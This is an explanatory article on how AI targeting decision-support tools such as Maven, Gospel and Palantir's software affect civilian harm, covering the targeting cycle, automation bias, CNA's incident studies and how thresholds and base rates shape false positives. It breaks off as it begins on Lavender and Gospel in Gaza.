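# AI targeting tools and civilian harm: how the effect depends on human use, settings, interfaces and training

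## What AI targeting tools do and how civilians come to be harmed

AI targeting tools are computer programs that help armed forces choose what to attack. They sort through drone video, satellite images, radar data and written intelligence reports, and flag vehicles, buildings or people that may be military targets. A person then decides whether to strike. The usual technical name is AI decision-support system, meaning software that analyses data and gives a person information or recommendations. A recommendation is any output that points towards a possible target, such as a box around a truck in a video, a score, a place in a ranking or a name. An operator is anyone who uses such output in a targeting decision, from a junior analyst to a commander.

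Militaries have used computers in this work for decades. Air-defence crews use programs to detect objects in the sky, and planners use others to calculate how far an aircraft can fly on its fuel. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, explain that these older programs follow fixed rules and typically give the same output every time for the same input. Newer tools use machine learning, which means the software finds statistical patterns in large collections of data. They can handle material that nobody could write rules for, such as thousands of hours of video, but it is often hard to trace how a given input led to a given output. Nadibaidze and colleagues also caution that the word "support" can mislead, since a tool can weaken an operator's judgement as well as help it.

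Some AI targeting tools only filter and flag information. Others forecast events, such as enemy troop movements, or recommend actions, for instance by nominating targets. An operator has far more to work out when a program outlines a truck in a video than when it puts the same truck at the top of a strike list.

### From intelligence to strike

Military doctrine describes targeting as a cycle. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), condenses several published doctrines into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. The phases often overlap, or work moves back and forth between them. To see how they fit together, suppose that a warehouse on the edge of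 a town may be storing rockets.

The cycle begins before anyone has noticed the warehouse, when commanders decide what the campaign is for (here, to stop rocket fire), what kinds of object count as targets, and how much risk to civilians they will accept. Software plays little direct part at this stage. Blanchard and Bruun consider its use more an aspiration than a reality, although wargames that use AI may influence the goals indirectly.

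In the identification phase, drones and satellites capture images of the town. Software compares the images with patterns from its training data and scores how closely the trucks outside the warehouse resemble rocket carriers. If the score passes a threshold that people have set, the tool flags the site. An analyst looks at the images, considers what else could explain the trucks, and compares the detection with other intelligence. Colleagues check the no-strike list, a register of places that must not be attacked, such as schools and hospitals. They also prepare a collateral damage estimate, which is a forecast of the civilian harm from a strike on the warehouse, and match a weapon to the target. AI can contribute to much of this. Armed forces reportedly already use it to nominate and rank targets, and some commentators suggest that it could improve the damage estimates by mapping critical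 infrastructure. A legal adviser may comment on the file, and a commander then approves the strike, rejects it or asks for more evidence. The review is the human check of a recommendation before that approval.

The warehouse may change between approval and attack, for example if families move in to shelter from the fighting. During the mission, software can track a target's location and suggest an available aircraft. People still have to judge whether the target matches what the commander approved, and they can call off the strike if it does not.

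In the assessment after a strike, software can compare images from before and after to estimate the physical damage. People decide whether to look for civilian casualties, whose reports to believe, and whether to correct any errors in the intelligence behind the strike, which could otherwise affect the next one.

The commander's approval is therefore one decision in a long series. Force is used during the mission, but Blanchard and Bruun point out that the decision to use it can originate in any of the three phases up to that moment. A ranking tool influences which possible targets an operator looks at first, and a filter influences which evidence about them the operator sees. An operator can have full formal authority over the warehouse strike and still be relying on information that other people's settings have already limited.

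### How decision support differs from an autonomous weapon

Public debate often conflates these tools with autonomous weapons, which, once activated, identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish the two mainly by how an error leads to harm. The typical error is a false positive, in which the machine wrongly flags a civilian or civilian object as a military target.

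| | Autonomous weapon | AI decision-support system |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the targeting cycle | Mission execution only | Potentially every phase |
| Choice of the particular target | The machine applies general choices that people made in advance | An operator interprets the output and chooses |
| Path from false positive to harm | Direct, unless something prevents the attack | Indirect: a person must accept the output and act on it |
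| Legal judgement | People make it before they activate the weapon | People make it with the output as one of their sources |
| Main concern | Users cannot foresee or control the effects | Users rely too heavily on the output |

The main safety argument for decision support is that a person can notice the tool's mistake before acting on it. How likely that is depends on how a force uses the tool. The same US Patriot air-defence missile system can run in a manual mode, in which a human operator engages the target, or an automatic mode, in which the system does so by itself. A decision-support tool can also become more autonomous without any change to its software. Blanchard and Bruun argue that if recommendations arrive quickly and operators approve them passively, the tool becomes an autonomous weapon in practice, with only nominal human oversight.

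They name three things that affect this risk. The first is the environment, since an error matters less where there are few civilians. The second is what the tool connects to. If a link automatically points a weapon at the detected object, it removes a step at which someone might have stopped the process. The third is the control architecture, their term for the rules and technical arrangements that determine who may authorise what, and under which conditions. They cite Israel's Gospel system, which reportedly recommends targets in rapid cycles while a human retains formal approval. An inspector can therefore learn very little about this risk from the words "decision support" in a procurement document.

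### The Maven Smart System

The main tool of this kind in the US armed forces is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to detect and track objects in the huge volume of footage from its drones and other surveillance aircraft. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said the project began because people who stare at a screen for sixteen hours a day get tired and miss things. The data-analysis company Palantir developed the current software. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official Marine Corps message that describes the platform as government-owned and contractor-operated.

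Maven combines data from satellites, drones, radars, other sensors and intelligence reports, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (2026). Vincent also lists troop records and supply data. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that the US command responsible for the Middle East drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and that the number has since grown. US officials put the volume of text at about six million pages a day, according to Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026).

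The operator works from a shared digital map. The software marks objects that may be enemy vehicles, buildings or weapons stores, and the operator can confirm or correct the labels. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes the next steps, which Stanley demonstrated in public in March 2026. The operator switches layers of data on and off, turns an object on the map into a "detection" with a few clicks, and moves it into a workflow. The system then proposes courses of action, including which aircraft or weapon to use, and the operator selects one and sends it forward. All this happens in one program, whereas decision-makers previously had to consult eight or nine.

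CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without any loss of rigour. That is plausible where operators spend the saved time on checking. But a force can also use that time to strike more targets, and the published figures suggest a very high tempo. In the US campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, or about one every three minutes. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Stanley later gave a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. At this tempo, the time available for review matters a great deal, but we cannot calculate from these figures how long anyone spent on a particular target, because many teams work in parallel and staff may have prepared some of the target files long before the war.

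Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and approve targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, told reporters in March that humans always make the final decision to engage, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. Neither statement covers how much those humans know or how often they refuse.

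On 9 March 2026 the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, signed a memo designating Maven a program of record, and gave officials until the end of September to complete the change. A program of record has its own line in the defense budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). Feinberg wrote that the designation would also bring rigorous testing standards and clear lines of accountability. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University who studies the system, told DefenseScoop that formal training had been missing because Maven lacked this status. Use of Maven grew before the training caught up, from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, and in October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands.

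Maven now produces possible targets and passes them to humans for review. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop they were also concerned that Maven, as a program of record, could in theory become the platform on which the military does its targeting outright, which they called "a big deal".

### Two routes to civilian harm

Air and artillery strikes kill civilians in two main ways. The first is a mistaken target, where the attacker hits the wrong thing, such as a family car mistaken for a military vehicle or a clinic that a database still lists as a barracks. The second is incidental harm, where the target is military but the strike also kills civilians in or near it. In the warehouse example, a building that turns out to hold only grain would be a mistaken target, while a strike on real rockets that brings down the house next door would cause incidental harm.

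A tool can prevent mistaken targets by catching what a tired analyst overlooks or by placing conflicting sources side by side. It can also create mistaken targets through false positives, or pass on a mistake that people made years earlier. Even software that recognises objects in images accurately and locates a building correctly can direct a missile to a school if the record of the building's use is out of date. Outdated intelligence appears to have played a part in the US strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, according to Reuters reporting cited in the opinion piece *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

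Better target recognition does not protect civilians near the target. Their safety depends on whether the attacker knows they are there, which weapon is used and when the strike takes place. AI tools affect this incidental harm mainly through collateral damage estimates and the detection of civilians. The danger is that a tool detects too few people, making a strike look safer than it is, whereas the danger with mistaken targets is that it flags too much. A tool could therefore reduce one kind of harm while leaving the other unchanged or making it worse.

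Speed affects both the number of strikes and the harm per strike. Blanchard and Bruun warn that faster decisions can lead forces to carry out more attacks in a short period, and to attack before anyone has discovered that civilians are present. If a tool halves the average harm per strike but the force carries out three times as many strikes, total harm rises by half.

### What the law requires of the attacker

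International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, places three duties on anyone who plans or carries out an attack. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets them out. The United States and Israel have not ratified the treaty, but the core duties bind them as customary law.

Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from fighters and civilian objects from military ones, and to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under the Protocol, an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one.

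Proportionality applies once the target is military. Attackers must not go ahead if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. There is no legal formula for this comparison, and it depends on what the commander could reasonably expect beforehand rather than on how many people died. A wrong estimate of who is inside a building therefore directly affects the legal judgement.

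The duty to take precautions in attack requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, to choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and to give effective warning where circumstances permit. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

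Distinction and the duty to verify mostly concern mistaken targets, while proportionality mostly concerns incidental harm. An attack can satisfy all three duties and still kill civilians, and an honest mistake after careful checking is not necessarily a violation. Someone judging whether a tool protects civilians therefore has to look at both legality and civilian harm.

States agree that none of these duties can pass to a machine. Blanchard and Bruun report wide agreement that the law allows people to use automated tools in reaching their judgements, within limits, but where those limits lie is unsettled. A tool's score gives a probability across many similar cases, whereas the duty to take precautions concerns a particular target at a particular time. It is also unclear whether states must put such software through the legal review that the Protocol requires for new weapons and methods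 of warfare. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that they must, at least where a tool is part of a weapon platform or influences how forces use their weapons. A state that takes a narrower view could field a targeting tool without that review.

### Relying on the machine too much or too little

A decision-support tool does harm only through the people who use it, so their attitude to its output matters as much as the output itself. Psychologists describe two opposite ways this attitude can go wrong.

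Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead an operator to act on wrong advice, for example by approving a tool's label of a truck as a rocket carrier although the video shows people unloading vegetables. It can also lead an operator not to act because no alert came. If a clinic is missing from the no-strike list, the screen shows no warning for the building, so nobody checks what it is or discovers the omission. This second form is harder to notice because a reviewer has no recommendation to question.

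Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's output when it should be followed. For example, a commander who has seen a targeting tool mistake a shed for a bunker might dismiss its correct warning that there are people inside a warehouse, and go ahead with the strike. This failure gets less attention than automation bias in debates about AI in war, but it can also kill civilians when the ignored output is a reason not to strike.

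The aim is calibrated trust, which means relying on a tool in proportion to its accuracy in the situation. Telling operators to be careful will not produce it, because it depends largely on other people's choices. Commanders and engineers set the thresholds and the limits on what the tool may flag and what a force may strike. Commanders also decide how much time a review gets and who has the authority to say no. Intelligence staff supply the records behind each recommendation and may or may not keep them current. Designers choose what appears on the screen, including how much doubt it shows. Trainers determine whether operators have seen the tool fail before they depend on it in war. After the strikes, someone has to decide whether to count the civilian dead, and without a count nobody can tell whether the other choices worked.

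## How much of the risk a tool can remove

The case that AI can protect civilians starts from the mistakes people make in targeting without it. On 3 October 2015 a US gunship attacked a hospital run by the aid group Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 civilians. The crew had been looking for a prison in the city, which the Taliban had under siege, but the coordinates they received from the ground were for an open field. About 400 metres away they found a building with the T shape they had been told to look for. After some discussion the ground controller cleared them to attack, and they fired 211 shells over an hour and a quarter.

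Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues (2024) report in *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations* that MSF had sent the hospital's coordinates to US and Afghan forces three days before the strike. The hospital was on the no-strike list at headquarters. But the military did not usually send that list over the data links its aircraft use, so neither the crew nor the troops on the ground could check the building against it.

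A program that compared the building with the list before the first shell was fired might have stopped the attack. It could have run the same comparison on every strike, even when the crew was tired or fixated on one building. Debate about military AI has mostly concerned whether machines can meet the legal duty not to attack civilians. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) think states should also ask how AI can help them meet the legal duty to take precautions. If software can easily reveal that a target is a hospital, leaving it out is hard to defend.

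How widely this argument applies depends on how many civilian deaths have causes that software could detect. The most detailed evidence comes from CNA, the US research organisation that published both reports.

### How CNA traced the causes of civilian harm

CNA's analysts began by studying friendly fire, which caused a significant fraction of US casualties in the 1991 Gulf War. They reconstructed individual incidents to find out what had gone wrong. When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, they used the same method on real strikes, drawing on investigation reports, digital records from combat systems and press coverage. In one case, the pilot had matched correct information about the enemy to the wrong location and hit friendly troops and civilians. The analysts then studied civilian casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan, and later in Syria, Somalia and Yemen. They have examined about 2,000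 incidents across these wars, looking for recurring mechanisms.

US forces in Afghanistan assumed that civilians died because they were close to a valid target, but CNA found that about half the time the military had mistaken civilians or a civilian building for a valid target. That share is for Afghanistan, not for all 2,000 incidents. Mistaken targets need different remedies from harm to people near a valid target. A precise bomb does not protect a family whose house the attacker has mistaken for a command post. Between 2006 and 2008, forces in Afghanistan tried to reduce the harm while misunderstanding its cause, and the number of incidents kept rising.

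Lewis and Ilachinski sort the causes into two types of mistaken target and three types of incidental harm, which they call collateral damage.

| Type | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Misperception (mistaken target) | Civilians look or behave like a threat, such as drivers who miss a checkpoint's warnings in the dust |
| Misassociation (mistaken target) | People attach information about a real target to the wrong car, building or person |
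| Accepted harm (incidental) | The attacker foresees civilian deaths and judges them proportionate |
| Unexpected presence (incidental) | Civilians are indoors and out of sight, arrive after the collateral damage estimate, or enter the area at the last moment |
| Unexpected effects (incidental) | The weapon misses, damages a neighbouring building or causes a secondary explosion |

CNA's 2023 paper *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* lists 12 pathways to harm. Every incident involved at least one of them, and CNA concludes that AI could at least partly mitigate all 12. This conclusion is a judgement about what software might do, not the result of a trial. In the 2022 report, Lewis and Ilachinski matched 33 kinds of AI application to the steps a force can take to protect civilians, and they acknowledge choosing the matches themselves.

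The incidents do support a narrower claim. In most of them, the attacker had not foreseen any civilian harm. Someone lacked a piece of information, and these tools are meant to supply information.

Lewis and colleagues name four failures that tend to combine when civilians are harmed: poor communication, limited knowledge of where civilians are and what they are doing, assumptions made without evidence, and neglect of safer alternatives. In Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in February 2010, an analyst watching drone video saw at least one child in a convoy. The drone crew heard about it, but the troops on the ground did not. The troops also did not know that the vehicles were driving away from them, and they called in helicopters that killed 27 civilians. If a strike like this requires several failures at once, fixing any one of them might prevent it. But software that detected the child would not have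 changed the outcome if its alert had also failed to reach the troops.

Lewis and colleagues note that CNA's evidence comes mainly from two decades of counterinsurgency and counterterrorism, and mainly from harm that nobody intended or foresaw. They expect commanders in a war between large armies to accept foreseen civilian deaths more often, and a warning that civilians are present will not by itself prevent those deaths. The data also exclude incidents that nobody recorded.

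Simpler remedies than AI can also reduce civilian harm. In Afghanistan, CNA's findings led to new guidance on air strikes and checkpoints, and civilian harm fell by 20 per cent within a year without machine learning. But remedies can increase harm when they are based on a poor understanding of the problem. Forces there stopped firing warning shots after a few had hurt civilians, and total harm rose because soldiers had lost one of their few ways to warn drivers.

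### The functions CNA proposes

Lewis and Ilachinski recommend four functions as starting points. All of them rely on techniques that already exist.

One tool that could reduce the risk is an alert when civilians enter the target area. Civilians entering the area unnoticed were among the leading causes of harm in recent US operations. Drone operators often zoom in just before a strike, so they may not notice someone walking towards the target until it is too late to abort the attack or steer the weapon away. Crews in Afghanistan learned to switch to a wider view before deciding to fire. An object detector like the one Project Maven uses to find targets could monitor the wider area continuously and alert the crew to anyone new.

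Another function would detect changes since the collateral damage estimate, which describes a single moment and may be made days or weeks before the strike. Software could compare the images used for the estimate with recent ones and flag small differences, such as extra cars beside a building. In 2022 armed forces had no standard tool for this. Lewis and Ilachinski describe another weakness that the comparison would not fix: the estimates rely on standard statistical models of where people are, but war disrupts people's routines, and nobody corrects the models against the results of actual strikes.

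A third alert would warn of swapped targets. A drone may follow a fighter's car for an hour, lose it behind a building and pick up a similar car that belongs to a civilian. Software could check whether the vehicle on the screen is still the original one.

Software could recognise protective symbols such as the red cross and red crescent. Crews miss these symbols when concentrating on a threat, and because many targeting sensors work in infrared, which makes colours hard to distinguish.

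Lewis and Ilachinski think AI could also build a picture of civilians' normal activity, and perhaps pause an attack automatically when certain risk factors appear. But in 2022 they judged two other protective measures too open-ended for AI: choosing a different tactic, and planning an operation so that troops never need heavy firepower near civilians.

They test these ideas on a strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021. During the US evacuation, analysts followed an aid worker's car by drone because it resembled one in an intelligence report. The driver stopped at a suspected Islamic State safe house and carried water containers that the analysts thought might hold explosives. A missile then killed the driver and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

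A record of civilian sites might well have helped. Two of the driver's stops were connected with the US-funded aid organisation that employed him. The US Agency for International Development knew the addresses because it sponsored the work, but nobody involved in the strike did. The record would have helped only if someone had entered them beforehand. An alert about people near the car would have been less certain to help. Lewis and colleagues report that members of the family were moving towards the car as the missile hit, so a warning about them could have come after the launch.

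### What is in use and what is still a proposal

Some current software comes close to these functions. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes two Palantir products. One, the Collateral Concern Check, requires operators to search for schools, hospitals, housing and similar places within a set distance of a proposed target. The search always includes the global no-strike list. Users choose the other sources, the distance and the number of checks.

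The Kunduz strike shows how much depends on the search radius and the location searched. A search around the coordinates the crew received would have examined an open field. It would have found the hospital only if the radius had been about 400 metres or more, or if somebody had run the search again on the building the crew chose.

Palantir's other product, Target Workbench, has optional AI that scans less structured material, such as news reports, aid agencies' documents, photographs and social media posts, for signs of civilians. It shows each sign to the operator as a detection to confirm or reject, and confirmed detections can then be used in later checks. Wrongly confirming a detection may lead the force to delay or cancel a lawful strike, but if the operator wrongly rejects one, the people who check the target later may never learn of it. An inspector would therefore learn more from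 the rejected detections than from the confirmed ones.

The US Air Force uses Target Workbench, and Palantir demonstrated its civilian-detection feature at a trade event in June 2025. This does not show that any unit uses the feature in operations.

Work on protective symbols has gone furthest in Australia. Lewis and Ilachinski report that the country's armed forces have run successful field experiments. Riotact (2023) describes an Australian system that detects the red cross, the red crescent and people with their hands raised as if surrendering. In Inside Unmanned Systems' *Eyes at the Edge*, Bornstein of Athena AI describes an exercise in which Australian defence scientists tested Athena AI's software on a changing scene with civilians and protected persons. Bornstein says that users made faster and more lawful decisions. This is a developer's account of an exercise, so it is only weak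 evidence of how the software would perform in war.

The United States does not specifically require targeting algorithms to recognise aid workers or protective emblems, according to Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, a 2026 proposal for such a requirement. The proposal argues that developers train targeting models mostly on signs of a threat, and that emblems appear to be missing from the training data or to be treated as background. Aid agencies can also resemble armed forces because they travel in convoys and armoured vehicles, work from guarded compounds, use a lot of radio equipment and talk regularly to armed groups.

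Under the proposal, the Pentagon would add a pass/fail test, which a model would fail if it recommended a strike where an emblem was present. Before deployment, commanders would have to confirm that the tool worked given the aid organisations and civilian conditions in their region. The International Committee of the Red Cross would lead work on shared training data and standards.

Fighters might paint red crosses on their vehicles, or someone might feed the model misleading images. Just Security replies that an enemy's crimes do not release an attacker from the duty to protect civilians. That is legally correct, but it doesn't settle what the software should do. CNA proposes an alert that leaves the decision to people, because a marked site can lose its protection, for example when fighters use it for attacks. A model that passes Just Security's test would instead make no recommendation.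 This protects better against hasty approval but gives fighters more reason to misuse the emblem.

Emblem recognition would also cover only a small share of civilian sites, since homes and most schools carry no emblem. Even the Kunduz hospital might have been hard to recognize. It had MSF flags on the roof and a logo visible from the air, but MSF's logo is not one of the emblems in the Geneva Conventions. The proposal acknowledges that models would have to learn many such logos. Until they do, automation bias could lead operators to treat a building without an alert as safe to attack.

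| Function | Status |
|---|---|
| Search for known civilian sites near a target | Available in Palantir's software; its reach depends on the user's settings and data |
| AI detections of civilians to confirm or reject | Optional in software that the US Air Force uses; Palantir demonstrated it in 2025 |
| Recognition of protective emblems | Field experiments in Australia; a proposed requirement in the United States |
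| Alert for people entering the target area | CNA proposal; Palantir's detections partly overlap with it |
| Detection of changes since the damage estimate | CNA proposal |
| Alert for swapped targets | CNA proposal |

In 2022 Lewis and Ilachinski saw no armed forces seeking equipment specifically to protect civilians, and called this a matter of political will. Some officers doubt that tools for protecting civilians would suit a larger war. David Deptula, a retired US general who led air operations in the early years of the war in Afghanistan, welcomes them for conflicts of that kind. But he told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they would not apply to a war with China, with thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day, many of them far from civilians. An unnamed Pentagon official told the magazine that speed makes the risk to civilians much higher, and that even small reductions in harm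 would be worth having. The official's view seems more persuasive for cities, where a large war would put the most people at risk, though Deptula's is stronger for targets such as a buried command post or a fleet at sea.

### Why some risk remains

A tool with all these functions would still overlook some civilians. Developers can fix the errors that come from bad engineering, but other errors have causes that better engineering cannot fully remove. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making*, a 2025 study from a research centre at Georgetown University, explains several of these causes.

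Machine-learning models often fail in situations that differ from their training data. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. If trained on pictures of Houston, it may do badly in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. Changes over time can have the same effect. Models that had predicted shopping and traffic well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. War changes habits even more. For example, a detector might learn that a building is empty at night, and then families start sleeping in its basement. Operators cannot always see that a model's performance has dropped, so the researchers recommend testing tools in varied conditions and telling users where they work badly.

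Just Security raises the possibility of such an error in two real strikes. In Kabul in 2021 and in southern Lebanon in November 2023, missiles hit civilian cars after people had loaded water containers into them. A model trained on years of car bombings might classify loading containers as a threat. The article makes clear that this is speculation, since the public does not know how either force selected its target. CNA's account of the Kabul strike attributes the judgement about explosives to human analysts, who, like software, can misapply an old pattern to a new situation.

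Missing information is harder to fix. Cameras cannot see people inside a building. Sensors cover some areas better than others, so an area that shows no activity may be one that no drone has visited. Enemies hide their equipment and plant false signs, and the things they hide best are often rare, so a model has few examples to learn from. In such cases CSET considers traditional intelligence work more valuable, because analysts can draw on a wider understanding of the context. Lewis and Ilachinski add more ordinary gaps, such as a building missing from an old database, a warehouse that has become a religious centre, or a hospital sign too worn to recognise. A tool may process all its data correctly and still be wrong about places like these.

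CSET distinguishes forecasts based on physical laws, such as where a missile will land, from forecasts of what people will do. Researchers can measure missiles and test their models against them, but they can observe thoughts and intentions only indirectly. A collateral damage estimate combines both kinds of forecast. Engineers can calculate how far fragments will travel, and AI may improve that calculation with details such as local building materials. More data may also help predict whether a family will be at home at four o'clock, but no amount of data will remove all the uncertainty. Probasco and colleagues compare this to a coin toss. A person who has watched thousands of tosses knows that the chance of heads is 50 per cent but still cannot predict the next one.

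An operator who sees a 95 per cent chance that a building is empty should expect people to be inside one in twenty such buildings on average, even if the tool's estimate is correct.

### Counting mistaken approvals

If errors will always remain, the number that reach a strike depends on how many recommendations a force handles and how well it reviews them. For mistaken targets, a simple formula shows the relationship:

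**mistaken approvals = recommendations × share that are wrong × share of the wrong ones that pass review**

Here "wrong" means a false positive. The share of false positives depends partly on the threshold, because a lower threshold usually flags more civilians along with more fighters. The invented numbers below compare a force before and after it gets a more accurate tool, which it uses to consider many more targets.

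| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations a day | 50 | 500 |
| Share that are wrong | 10% | 5% |
| Wrong recommendations a day | 5 | 25 |
| Share of the wrong ones that pass review | 20% | 40% |
| Mistaken approvals a day | 1 | 10 |

The tool's error rate has halved, but reviewers now let through twice the share of errors, so the risk that a given recommendation is wrong and passes review is still 2 per cent. Because the tool makes ten times as many recommendations, the number of mistaken approvals each day is ten times higher. The developer could report half as many errors per recommendation, and the reviewers could say that they now catch 15 mistakes a day instead of four. Both statements would be true but would give a false impression.

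With the same accuracy, the new tool would produce a different result if the commander used it differently. If it made 50 recommendations a day and reviewers still missed 20 per cent of the errors, they would mistakenly approve one recommendation every two days, half as many as before the new tool. If it made 500 a day, reviewers would have to catch 24 of the 25 wrong ones to return to one mistaken approval a day.

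The increase in volume is realistic. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that 20 people in a US Army corps used Maven in 2022 to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. Functions meant to protect civilians can also increase the number of strikes. Deptula recalls planners saying in 2015 that a target in Syria could take more than 45 days to approve, because the rules for some targets required complete certainty that no civilian would be harmed. Software that offered such assurance sooner would shorten the wait, and the force could then strike more often. Neither example includes the share of recommendations that were wrong or the number of errors that passed review, so they can't be used to calculate how many strikes were actually approved by mistake.

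Counting mistakes by the day can exaggerate the harm from a faster tool if the list of targets is fixed. Suppose a campaign has exactly 5,000 possible targets. At 50 a day it lasts 100 days, and at 500 a day it lasts ten. With the numbers in the table, both versions end with 100 mistaken approvals, and the faster one might spare civilians three months of war. In Gaza, however, the list reportedly was not fixed. Air & Space Forces Magazine cites a *Washington Post* investigation which found that Israeli forces used AI to generate new targets after they had exhausted a list they had compiled over years. The Israeli military says that human analysts make the final call and that their decisions comply with the law. An assessor should ask for the total number of recommendations over a campaign as well as the daily rate, and ask whether the tool helped a force work through its list or made the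 list longer.

The formula also does not account for mistaken approvals that cause no deaths, for example because the crew calls off the strike or the building is empty. Errors can come in groups, as when one outdated record leads to recommendations for a whole row of houses, and an average does not show the days when this happens.

Strikes on correctly identified targets also cause incidental harm. In the second version of the example, 475 of the 500 daily recommendations are correct. Suppose that reviewers approve 400 of those 475, and that one in twenty of the resulting strikes kills a civilian. Each day, 20 strikes on real military targets would then kill civilians. Even if all ten mistaken approvals also led to strikes that killed civilians, a perfect target detector would prevent only 10 of the 30 deadly strikes.

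## Setting the thresholds and limits

The example above assumed that 5 or 10 per cent of a tool's recommendations were wrong. In practice, that share depends largely on choices people make before the tool recommends anything. Other early choices determine how many people die when people act on a wrong recommendation.

The broadest choice is who or what counts as a target. A force may target only senior commanders and rocket launchers, or it may add every low-ranking fighter and the people who handle an armed group's money. This choice also affects the software, because engineers train the model on labelled examples. If the labels treat civil defence workers as members of an armed group, the model will flag other people whose daily routines and phone use resemble those of civil defence workers.

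A lower threshold flags more civilians as well as more fighters, so someone has to decide how many extra civilians it is acceptable to flag to find one more fighter. Because no calculation can settle this, it is a commander's decision, even if an engineer enters the number.

A force must also decide how certain it has to be before it strikes. It might require two independent sources besides the tool's flag, or one, or none. Michael Schmitt, a professor of international law, explains in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) that the law requires reasonable grounds to believe that the target is lawful. That standard cannot be expressed as a score. In *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Noah Sylvia argues that other kinds of intelligence should back up any identification unless the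 model's certainty is close to 100 per cent, and preferably even then.

The limit on incidental harm can be a separate judgement for each strike or a number that commanders fix in advance. US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan used one called the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value". A fixed number can protect civilians if exceeding it requires review by someone more senior. But it becomes dangerous if officers treat every strike below it as already justified, since proportionality depends on the military value of the particular target.

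Finally, someone decides who may approve a strike. The effect of a limit of ten civilian deaths depends on whether only a general can use it or hundreds of mid-ranking officers can. Leaders can change any of these rules by order without modifying the software, as the United States did with its strike rules in Somalia.

### One model at two thresholds

Suppose that 500 combatants and 10,000 civilians live in a town, and that a model scores all of them. The numbers are invented.

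| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Combatants flagged | 250 | 450 |
| Civilians flagged | 20 | 200 |
| Total flags | 270 | 650 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 7% | 31% |
| Share of all 10,500 people classified correctly | 97.4% | 97.6% |

The loose threshold wrongly flags 2 per cent of the town's civilians, which is 200 people. The town has 20 civilians for every combatant, so combatants make up about 5 per cent of the population. Statisticians call this share the base rate. When the base rate is low, even a small error rate among civilians produces many false positives compared with the number of combatants the tool finds.

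The last row of the table shows why "accuracy" can mislead. A developer could truthfully report that the loose threshold is slightly more accurate, because most of the people the model classifies correctly are civilians it does not flag. Even a tool that never flagged anyone would classify about 95 per cent of people correctly.

Lowering the threshold adds 380 flags, of which 200 are combatants and 180 are civilians. A commander who lowers it because the force has run out of targets therefore gets new ones that are wrong 47 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for the whole list.

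The error rate can also rise when the model and threshold stay the same. If 400 of the combatants leave town, the model at the strict threshold flags 50 combatants and 20 civilians, so 29 per cent of its flags are wrong. At the loose threshold it flags 90 combatants and 200 civilians, so 69 per cent are wrong. An error rate measured in one district or month may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate in the next.

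The strict threshold has a cost too. It misses half the combatants, some of whom may go on to kill soldiers or civilians. A force can reasonably disagree with its critics about where to set the threshold, but it should know what it is choosing. A reviewer can find out by asking for counts instead of percentages:

- How many people or objects does the tool flag at the threshold now in use, and how many in a random sample of those flags were wrong?
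- Who checked the sample, and what did they count as a correct flag?
- Where and when did they take it, and has the threshold, the area or the population changed since?
- Who last changed the threshold, and why? How many flags did the change add, and what share of the added flags were wrong?

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The most detailed public evidence about such settings in a real war comes from Israel's bombing of Gaza, which began after Hamas-led fighters killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took roughly 250 hostages on 7 October 2023. The dispute centres on two tools: Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which points analysts towards buildings, tunnels and other objects, and Lavender, which deals with people.

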